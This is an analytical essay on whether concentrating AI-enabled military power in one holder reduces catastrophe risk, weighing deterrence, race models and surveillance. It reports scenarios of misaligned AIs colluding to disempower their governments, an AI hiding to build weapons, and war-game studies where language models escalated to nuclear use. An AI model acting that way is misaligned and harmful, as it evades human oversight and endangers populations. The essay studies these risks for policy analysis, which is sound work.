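# Whether Concentrating AI Military Power Lowers the Risk of Catastrophe, and How Well Aligned the AI Must Be

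## The choice to be judged and its terms

Advances in artificial intelligence may let one government, company or person build a military force that nobody else can resist. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether that would be safer than a world of many armed rivals and how reliable the AI behind such a force would have to be.

A nuclear-armed state in the mid-2030s might have AI do most of its weapons engineering while its rival keeps missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines. Those missiles have protected the rival because an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them at once and could not afford the means. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that an AI lead could lower the cost. In his example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defending against many missiles costs far more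 than building them. If AI engineering cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, defense becomes cheaper. The same savings would buy radar satellites that detect the wakes of submarines and underwater drones that follow them. Pimpale thinks very accurate low-yield warheads could limit the deaths from such a strike to tens of thousands, which he places within the range of wars that states are willing to start.

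Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, gave reasons for doubt in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The attacker must find every submarine at the same moment, and one that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads. The rival will also jam sensors and play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe a system that reported the position of every Chinese warhead with complete certainty. Both allow that AI progress too fast for the rival to respond to could change the answer.

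So the government must decide whether to continue before it knows whether the advantage will ever materialise. If it continues, the rival may sabotage the government's AI, bomb its data centres or keep missiles ready to launch at short notice. If it stops, the rival may gain the advantage first. Citizens deciding whether to support the project must also consider that a force that can disarm a nuclear power can subjugate the country that built it.

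### Power and catastrophe

*AI-enabled military power* is the ability to coerce or destroy by means of AI. It includes autonomous weapons, cyberattack, AI that commands forces, and weapons that AI designed, such as the cheap interceptors above. Whether something counts depends on its effect, not on the size of the AI behind it. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) defines "AI weaponization" similarly, to include both deliberate use of an AI for harm and a present capability for harm, whatever the developer meant the system for.

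A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals, including nuclear powers. Including nuclear powers makes this a very demanding standard. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, as Winter-Levy observed, but the United States still cannot force Russia to give way on anything Russia cares about enough. Under Pimpale's test in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a state has the advantage if it can disable all other nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Whether a technology provides the advantage also depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today.

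The *sole holder* is the one person, group, company, state or coalition whose AI-enabled military power no one else can resist. *Concentration* is movement towards a world with a sole holder. *Spread* is a world in which several or many independent actors hold AI able to do catastrophic harm. Widespread use of chatbots that can't do such harm doesn't count as spread. A world in which nobody builds AI able to do such harm has neither a sole holder nor spread.

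*Catastrophe* means human extinction, lasting loss of human control to AI, a war that ruins civilisation, or a tyranny that cannot be undone. Such dangers are kept apart because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, *alignment*, meaning giving an AI the aims its makers intended, does not remove the danger of new weapons of mass destruction or of takeover by the humans who control the AI. They are answering the many people who expect very powerful AI and treat its alignment as the only thing that matters.

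Tyranny needs the most careful definition because it is already common. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, require three steps: AI lets a small group acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A dictatorship that collapses when the dictator dies does not reach the third step. They argue that AI could prevent such a collapse, because rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse, and loyal machines could replace all of them.

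*Power-seeking* means gaining or keeping power beyond what others have authorised. People and states do it, and an AI may too, if training has left it with aims that more power would serve. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) describes how the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries, if both were badly misaligned, might cooperate to disempower both governments. Any comparison between one holder of AI military power and many therefore has to cover the AIs as well as their owners.

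An AI can be trustworthy in two ways. An *obedient AI* reliably does what its holder intends, while an *AI with good values* acts well by its own standards, even against its holder's orders. If a president orders the arrest of parliament, the obedient AI complies, but the AI with good values may refuse. That refusal protects everyone if the AI's judgement is sound, but if its judgement is bad, nobody can overrule it. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects builders to choose obedience. He reasons that the people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's, and that an AI that takes instructions may also be easier to build and correct. Obedience does not ensure that the orders are good, as *Machines of Faithful Obedience* also notes.

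### Bad but best available

The case for a sole holder is rarely enthusiastic. Its fullest statement comes from Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, who calls it at most a "best-of-bad-options future". ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly every task.) Laid out step by step, the argument has five premises:

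1. Superintelligence is coming.
2. Its spread to many holders would be very dangerous.
3. A sole holder can emerge without disaster on the way.
4. That holder, and the AI it relies on, would be tolerable.
5. Nothing better is within reach.

The conclusion needs all five, and evidence can count for or against each.

Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if AI keeps improving with scale, which many laboratory leaders expect and other researchers doubt.

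For the second, Herd compares strong AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. Someone with such an AI can order it to hide, improve itself and invent weapons. Each holder knows that the others can do the same, and the first to strike probably wins. This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if all held back, but there is no second round in which to punish anyone who doesn't. The premise depends on whether at least one cheap, devastating weapon is *offence-dominant*, meaning much cheaper to use than to defend against. Herd's opponent, who writes as cousin_it, doubts that small groups will ever gain that much power over everyone else. In the discussion of their joint debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026), cousin_it argued that the most likely candidates for such a weapon are self-replicating ones, such as engineered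 germs and computer worms, and that the world's "immune systems" against them improve along with the weapons.

Herd's own earlier essay contains some of the best evidence against the third premise. He wrote there that a leader without an enormous lead would have to hack rival projects and then monitor everyone, and that the attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. A rival might also launch a *preventive attack*, striking now because it expects to be too weak later. There are records of how nuclear powers have behaved when they saw their deterrent at risk, and of much of the engineering that a disarming strike would need.

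For the fourth premise, Herd estimates a 1–10% chance of a truly horrible outcome from the individuals most likely to end up in control. He reasons that most people feel more empathy than cruelty, and that perfectly secure power removes the fear that makes rulers vicious. He acknowledges that the estimate is a guess, and no ruler has ever held power that secure. The estimate also assumes that the AI obeys. If it doesn't, the character of the person in control hardly matters. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that once a single AI dominates, the whole future depends on whether that AI is aligned.

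The fifth premise is more about politics than technology. Herd would prefer a slowdown or a pause if one were possible, and says that he and cousin_it agree it would be better to build no superintelligence, or one with good values, than to choose between one master and many. He backs concentration because he expects neither to happen. Evidence that states can agree on limits and check each other's compliance would therefore weaken his case, even if his claims about psychology are correct.

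*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps that disagree about these premises. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will keep control of it and gain a decisive strategic advantage. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect equally fast progress but think humans will lose control of the AI, so for them the fourth premise fails. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone a weapon that beats all others. On their view the first premise mostly fails, and the sole holder that the other premises describe would not exist. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between the camps.

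### Four risks to estimate

Turning the argument into a comparison takes four quantities, each the chance of a catastrophe from one source.

The first, *s*, is the chance of catastrophe from AI military power spreading to many holders. It includes wars among them, attacks by small groups, and AIs that escape a holder's control, since more projects mean more opportunities to build a misaligned system. The other three are the chances of catastrophe from concentrating that power in a sole holder: *t* from conflict on the way there, such as a preventive attack that grows into nuclear war, *h* from misuse by the holder, and *m* from misalignment of the holder's AI. The comparison is between *s* and the other three taken together.

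Some events could go under two headings, so each is counted once, according to how the harm comes about. Suppose a laboratory skips three months of safety tests because a competitor is close behind, and years later its AI turns on the holder. The race caused the shortcut, but the harm comes through the AI, so it counts in *m* and not in *t*. If the competitor's government bombs the laboratory and a ruinous war follows, that counts in *t*. If the AI works as intended and the holder uses it to enslave a continent, that counts in *h*. Counting the same shortcut twice would make concentration look worse than it is.

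The kind of AI also shifts risk between *h* and *m*. An obedient AI does not reduce *h*, because it would not resist a bad order. An AI built to have good values would reduce *h*, but it would increase *m* if its builders got those values wrong.

The *bar for alignment* is the highest chance of AI misalignment at which an arrangement is still safer than its alternative. A lower maximum chance means a higher bar. Nobody has measured any of the four risks, and all figures for them, including Herd's, are judgements.

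### Who holds this power in late 2026

Nobody has a decisive strategic advantage today. The leading AI companies are too closely matched for any of them to have one. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years. On its October index, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a newer Google model then took the lead and lost it in November to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65.

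Cotra does not find this closeness reassuring. She argues that once AI does most AI research, a lead of the same few months could mean a far larger gap in capability, perhaps enough for a company to threaten its own government.

The gap between countries is wider. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models behind by seven months on average and never by less than four. The latest estimate, in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, is six and a half months. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, with export controls among the pressures on them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), however, describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. Its overview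 also warns that models are improving faster than the tests, which may explain the conflict, since a test cannot distinguish the best models when they all score near the maximum.

Computing power is more lopsided. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, by 80,000 Hours' figures, and American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. A few companies are also chokepoints in the supply of computing power. Stead and Hobbs report that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

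The military power this gives is much harder to measure, because the public indexes test coding, science and office work. Militaries do use AI. Segal notes that Claude supported American operations in Iran even as the Pentagon was designating Anthropic, its maker, a supply-chain risk. But a disarming strike also needs satellites, interceptors and factories, which no benchmark counts. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none had a clear answer.

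At the other end of the scale, AI is already spreading. According to Epoch AI, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Companies can slow the spread of particular abilities. For example, OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers.

Battlefield AI needs much less computing power than any of these models. Gupta and Reddie describe how Ukraine's military deploys, at scale, models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on boards roughly 14 times less powerful than a high-end Nvidia chip. They also cite a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to pick out the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Limits on advanced chips do little to stop such work. These weapons can kill soldiers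 and sink ships, but they cannot end a civilisation, so their diffusion does not yet count as spread in the sense that matters for *s*. That would change if AI made far more destructive weapons as easy to copy.

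## Estimating the risk if AI weapons spread to many holders

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument that weapons could become too easy to obtain. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

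Bostrom calls a technology that does harm but doesn't destroy civilisation a grey ball. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines a world where a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough to build one. Very few people want to destroy a city, but among billions some would do it from hatred or delusion, for ransom, or just to see what happens. A few hundred of them could ruin civilisation if each destroyed a city.

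Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing secret crimes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A probability for the hypothesis could not serve directly as *s*, because his threshold is lower. He counts the death of 15% of the world's people as devastation, and humanity might well recover from that.

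How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage it can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could release a germ that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Bostrom calls this kind of danger "easy nukes".

He describes another scenario, "safe first strike", in which a new technology makes missile submarines easy to track and launches hard to detect. Only a few states would own nuclear weapons, and their leaders might be ordinary, cautious people. But a state could survive only by striking first, so fear alone could start a war.

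### Why AI might leave no stable balance

Herd expects AI to bring something like both dangers. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, he argues that distributed power worked in the past because no kind of power let its owner quickly create new kinds, but an AI that can invent weapons and build a better AI would. Two rivals who are evenly matched in March might be hopelessly unequal by June because one of them has a weapon that did not exist in March. His examples include tailored viruses, tiny assassin drones and deflected asteroids, though he admits that he is not a military technologist.

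If the first holder to strike probably wins, it matters who strikes first. In the discussion under his earlier essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd argued that the most ruthless holder tends to move first, because decent people would hesitate to send an AI into hiding to prepare an attack. One commenter objected that if the first attack wins so easily, a responsible government could use the same advantage to stop everyone else from building such AI. Herd replied that the attempt could succeed and still be bloody, and that the worst actor might be the one to make it. The spread of AI weapons would then be temporary and would end with a single holder, who would probably be a bad one.

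This scenario requires an AI that can build factories and outgrow its rivals while those rivals, who also have AI, are looking for it. Herd suggests it could build them underground or in space. Staying hidden seems hardest at the start, when the AI still depends on other people for chips and electricity.

Herd also limits his claim. He would keep AI widely available up to the point where it threatens humanity's existence, and he thinks today's downloadable models probably make the world safer. In a footnote, he adds that he would be undecided between concentration and spread if badly misaligned AI were not a concern. So for him, a large part of *s* is the chance that one of many projects builds a superintelligence that nobody controls, and better alignment methods would reduce that chance.

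### Adding up the holders

Suppose, as a made-up example, that each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, whether by attack, by accident or through a misaligned AI. The probability that one holder causes no catastrophe in a year is then 0.999. If the holders' risks are independent, the probability that none of *n* holders causes one is 0.999ⁿ, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

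| Holders | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years | Chance in one year if defences stop 99% of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 0.002% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

More years raise the risk in the same way as more holders. Ten holders over a century face the same 63% risk as a thousand holders over one year, because both add up to a thousand holder-years. Herd relies on this logic when he writes that accidents or defections, if possible, will happen eventually.

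Nuclear weapons provide the only record for checking the 0.1% figure. The nine nuclear-armed states have held them for roughly 500 state-years, counted from each state's first weapon, without a nuclear war between them. If the yearly chance were 0.1% per state, there would be no such war over that period about 60% of the time. At 0.5%, there would be none about 8% of the time. The record is therefore evidence against much higher figures but is consistent with 0.1% or anything lower. It may also make the states look safer than they were, because some scholars, as Bostrom notes, think the world avoided nuclear war only with a good deal of luck.

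The assumption that holders' risks are independent matters most when there are many holders. Whether a cheap weapon with no defence against it is possible depends on physics and biology, so the answer is the same for every holder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a weapon is possible, in which case each holder has a 1% chance of using it each year. Otherwise, no holder can cause a catastrophe. The average risk is still 0.1% a year per holder, and ten holders still give a total risk of about 1% a year. But a thousand holders give about 10%, instead of the 63% they would give if their risks were independent, because adding holders cannot make the weapon possible.

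Removing holders then lowers the risk less than one would expect. Cutting their number from a thousand to five hundred lowers it only from 10% to 9.9%. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be.

Holders can also make one another more dangerous. If the risk comes from conflicts between holders, it depends on the number of pairs, which grows faster than the number of holders. Two holders make one pair, and ten make 45. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the annual risk with ten holders would be 4.4%.

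The yearly risk could also change over time. If ten holders learned from near misses and halved their yearly risk every five years, the total risk over all future time would be about 7%, compared with 63% in the first century alone at a constant rate. Weapons that became cheaper each year would instead raise the yearly risk. Herd's "eventually" does not hold if the yearly risk falls fast enough.

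### Whether defences could keep up

A defence that stops 99% of attempts reduces the risk from a thousand holders to the risk from ten holders with no defence in place. With a million holders, the same defence makes almost no difference to the risk. To bring the annual risk from a million holders down to 1%, defences could let through only one attempt in 100,000.

As weapons improve, cousin_it expects the world's "immune systems" to improve too. In his examples, someone else's AI can design a cure for a virus made in a basement, police drones can shoot down an assassin's drone, and a security agency's AI can block a cyberattack. He also expects larger weapons to be easier for governments to detect.

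The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, poison, germs, hacking or any similar means. Without such data, the trend is an assumption, but the lack of data does not refute Bostrom, because past data would be a poor guide to weapons that AI designs.

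Some technologists favor defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technology, such as germ detectors and rapid vaccine production, before the weapons it has to stop. Bostrom's broader principle of "differential technological development" also includes slowing the most dangerous research. He thinks this can gain time but cannot by itself solve cases where protection stays much harder than destruction.

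Herd replies that defence would have to win in every field, because one unstoppable weapon is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten kinds of weapon become possible, and each has an independent 90% chance of being defensible. The chance that all ten are defensible is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Cost also favours the attacker, who chooses where to strike. A country could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on missile interceptors and still lose a city to a bomb in a shipping container. Similarly, releasing two engineered germs instead of one costs the attacker little more, but the defender has to prepare for both.

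The 35% figure again depends on assuming independence, this time between kinds of weapon. The rejoinder also doesn't justify the step from a weapon being unstoppable to anyone being able to use it. No country has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, but no terrorist group has nuclear missiles, because the materials are very hard to make and governments guard them. If only states can build the unstoppable weapon, there will be few holders, and deterrence may work on them.

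Deterrence needs an identifiable opponent with something to lose. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after any attack, and nuclear strategists widely credit this with stabilising the Cold War. The threat of retaliation does not stop someone willing to die, and after an anonymous pandemic there may be nobody to retaliate against. In 2024 Herd thought that a handful of governments with superintelligence could survive for a time, but not indefinitely, and pointed out that the nuclear standoff has only ever had nine participants. In his 2026 essay he accepted that deterrence may hold through a transition, but doubted that it would outlast a long run of new weapons or the settlement of space. AIs that restrain one another might help, provided they do not collude.

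### Policing and surveillance

If some attacks would get through and some attackers cannot be deterred, governments have to stop people before they act. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" illustrates what that might take. Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings and passes suspicious scenes to officers, who can send police or a drone. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. A government could not build it in the hours or days between a dangerous discovery and its first use, so it would have to build the system in advance and leave much of it idle.

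Herd expects monitoring to become more intrusive over time. As computing and manufacturing become more efficient, a dangerous project fits into a smaller space, so inspectors have to look inside more buildings. An AI model that takes a huge data centre to train this year may take a modest one later, so a government that delays will have more people to watch.

Whoever runs such a surveillance system can see everyone's plans, including plans to resist. Herd concludes that the system would create the concentrated power that spreading AI was supposed to avoid. He mentions one possible way to prevent this. Several parties would share control through encryption, and AIs that anyone can inspect would answer narrow security questions without revealing anything else. When he raised the idea of encrypted surveillance in 2024, he did not know whether it was possible.

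But it does not follow that policing requires a sole holder. A surveillance state can have overwhelming power over its own citizens without having it over other states, so ten governments could each watch their own people. Bostrom adds that every state would have to do this, because anyone could build the weapon in a state that refused. His solution is strong global governance, though he notes that, in theory, a superpower dominant enough to impose surveillance on everyone would also suffice.

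Watching citizens does little to stop states that are tempted to strike first. Bostrom thinks it might even make the problem worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their people very effectively.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Militaries already use AI, so the risk from a few rival states may come to depend on what AI recommends in a crisis. Researchers have begun to test what language models would do by having them play national leaders.

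*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 games in all. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, with 30 options from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the model whose action was replaced learned that the change was unintended.

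In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning a full-scale attack on the enemy's homeland. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme choices to that level. No model picked any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

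GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It crossed the nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every match against the other models when there was no deadline, but won 75% when there was. The only game without nuclear use was a 40-turn game it played against itself.

Payne's rules, however, reward escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory wins the game. Mutual destruction occurs only when both sides choose all-out war in the same turn, so a player who launches alone can win. In at least one scenario, the models were also told that the opportunity might not come again. A model that plays this game well will escalate, whatever it might advise a real president. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few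 for statistical confidence in all the findings and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested, as they now have.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a design without winners. Its 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, put real countries in the leader's role. Eight models chose among fixed options shown in random order, and five runs of every prompt produced about 380,000 answers. Depending on the model, 8–23% of the answers to the escalation scenarios were a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Most of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers.

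Payne's 95% is higher than the 1.9% partly because it counts whole games rather than individual answers. His games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision independently had a 1.9% chance of leading to nuclear use, about 45% of 31-decision games would include it, just as a small risk per holder becomes a large total risk when there are many holders. His scoring rules and prompts may explain much of the remaining gap.

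The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three models chose them more often when the prompt added that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response.

Even the language of the prompt can affect what a model recommends. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the last round of a contest over an invented resource, in which only one side had nuclear weapons and the other could not retaliate. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Because only one side is armed with nuclear weapons, the game is less relevant to the spread of AI weapons than to how a sole holder's AI might behave.

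None of these percentages is an estimate of a state's yearly risk, because the experiments begin in a crisis, while a real state may go decades without one, and a person would still have to accept the AI's advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. For *s*, the useful comparison is between leaders with AI advice and leaders without it. The nearest evidence is an earlier war game about a US-China crisis, in which, Payne reports, language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts. The instability also means that a military that finds a model restrained in one setting cannot assume it will stay restrained under a deadline.

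### What would raise or lower the estimate

The number of possible holders depends on how much dangerous AI costs to build. OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) describes the two extremes. If the crucial abilities take far more computing than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China will reach them. If they take very little, small groups may be able to develop destabilising weapons. Epoch AI puts the best downloadable models four months behind the best closed ones, which suggests that defenders would have little time to prepare once a dangerous ability first appeared.

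Cheap AI raises *s* less if the weapon still needs something scarce. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would own a synthesis machine. An AI that can design a germ is less dangerous if its user cannot get the DNA. Evidence that an attacker could do without such suppliers would raise *s* sharply.

If a few states hold AI weapons, the risk depends heavily on whether missile submarines can stay hidden. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on these submarines to deter attack. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. The newest American missile submarines would then face sensors that their planners did not expect to exist during the boats' working lives. The risk also depends on how fast AI advances, because sudden gains give a state that has fallen behind less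 time to respond and make a preventive attack more tempting.

The most common mistake in estimating *s* is to treat two nuclear powers and a million users as the same case because both are alternatives to a sole holder. For two powers, *s* is roughly each one's yearly risk times two times the number of years. At the invented rate of 0.1%, that is 2% over a decade. Slower decisions in a crisis and forces that can survive a first strike would lower it. For a million users, the individual rate hardly matters, because someone among them will try. Their *s* is close to the chance that AI gives them access to an unstoppable weapon, and nobody has measured that chance.

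The danger of a million people being able to make a plague is a good reason to restrict the means of making one, but two or even nine governments could enforce that restriction. The case for a sole holder needs evidence that even a few states with such AI would be too dangerous, and the threat from individual terrorists doesn't provide it. Conversely, eight decades without nuclear war don't prove that everyone can safely have powerful AI, because that record covers at most nine governments, all of which had cities that retaliation could destroy.

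## Estimating the risk of the race to become the sole holder

Even if the evidence showed that a few states with powerful AI would be too dangerous, one of them would still have to become the sole holder, and its competitors would try to get there first or stop it. Developers in a hurry may skip precautions, which makes the winner's AI more likely to be misaligned and so raises *m*. A state that expects to lose may also attack while it still can, and this risk makes up most of *t*. *m* and *t* need separate estimates because a change that reduces one can increase the other. For example, a large lead gives the leader time to take precautions, but it may also frighten a rival into attacking.

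### How competition reduces safety

Most formal work on AI races starts from a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

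Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two teams with full enmity have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and both know these values. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3. The other team could beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. That would leave it almost a 20% chance of success, which it would accept because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader foresees this and cuts its own safety to 0.3. It need not go lower, because the other team could then win only by taking no precautions, and a victory that always ends in disaster is worthless. The more capable team therefore wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

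In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, either halving the enmity or doubling the lead would double the leader's safety level to 0.6 and cut the chance of disaster to 40%.

Averaged over all possible capabilities between 0 and 1, two teams with full enmity cause a disaster 67% of the time, and five teams do so 83% of the time. If the maximum capability is 2 instead of 1, so that skill matters more relative to shortcuts, the figure for two teams falls to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that ignorance lowers the risk. With a maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own.

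These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that a team can always make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence completely safe at any speed, so a real developer without competitors would still run some risk, and competition would add to it.

In the model, a team with no rivals has no reason to skip precautions, but teams competing to become the only developer cut theirs before anyone has won. The race therefore creates the danger that having a single developer would remove. Armstrong and colleagues recommend getting teams to merge, which reduces the number of competitors without a race.

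### When a state would rather pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to two superpowers, with the United States and China in mind. In their model, each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI. A pausing state takes maximum precautions and runs no such risk. It can still win, so "pausing" here is closer to developing superintelligence slowly than to giving it up.

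The outcome depends on four quantities. The *capability gap* is how far one state is ahead. The *winner's advantage* runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. *Technological uncertainty* about what it takes to build superintelligence gives the weaker state a better chance. The *cost of losing control*, *C*, is measured against the benefit of a safe win, so a state with a *C* of 5 thinks losing control would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good.

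The 15% is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues chose with expert surveys in mind. In surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or a permanent loss of control. Those answers don't distinguish the risk if a state races from the risk if it pauses, and the model depends on that difference.

The table, calculated from the model's formulas, shows how harmful losing control must be for pausing to be in a state's interest. Unless otherwise stated, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale).

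| Situation | *C* above which pausing pays if the rival pauses | *C* above which pausing pays if the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, uncertainty of 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader, with a gap of 0.2 | always pays | 1.4 |
| Laggard, with a gap of 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The first row contains three of the model's four "strategic worlds". If *C* is below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does ("Preemption"). Between equal rivals, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, which is worth the risk of disaster when *C* is this low. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races ("Trust"). Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony").

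The fourth world, "Subversion", arises only when there is a gap between the two states. Suppose *C* is 2 and the gap is 0.2, so the leader would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. The leader pauses, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if it pauses too and a 38% chance if it races, so it races. The total chance of disaster is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both had raced. But two equal states with the same *C* could both have paused and run no risk, if they trusted each other.

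A government that expected a loss of control to cause human extinction would presumably put *C* well above 8.9. But governments act on what they believe, and Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of that evidence predates the second Trump administration, which has promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race.

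*C* may also matter less than this model implies. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals may race as if there were no shared risk, however large the catastrophe would be. The disagreement is over whether one state's restraint lowers the risk for everyone. In Roussel and colleagues' model it does, because a careful state sometimes wins. But if a reckless rival would cause the same disaster anyway, a state gains no safety by holding back, so the size of the disaster does not affect its decision.

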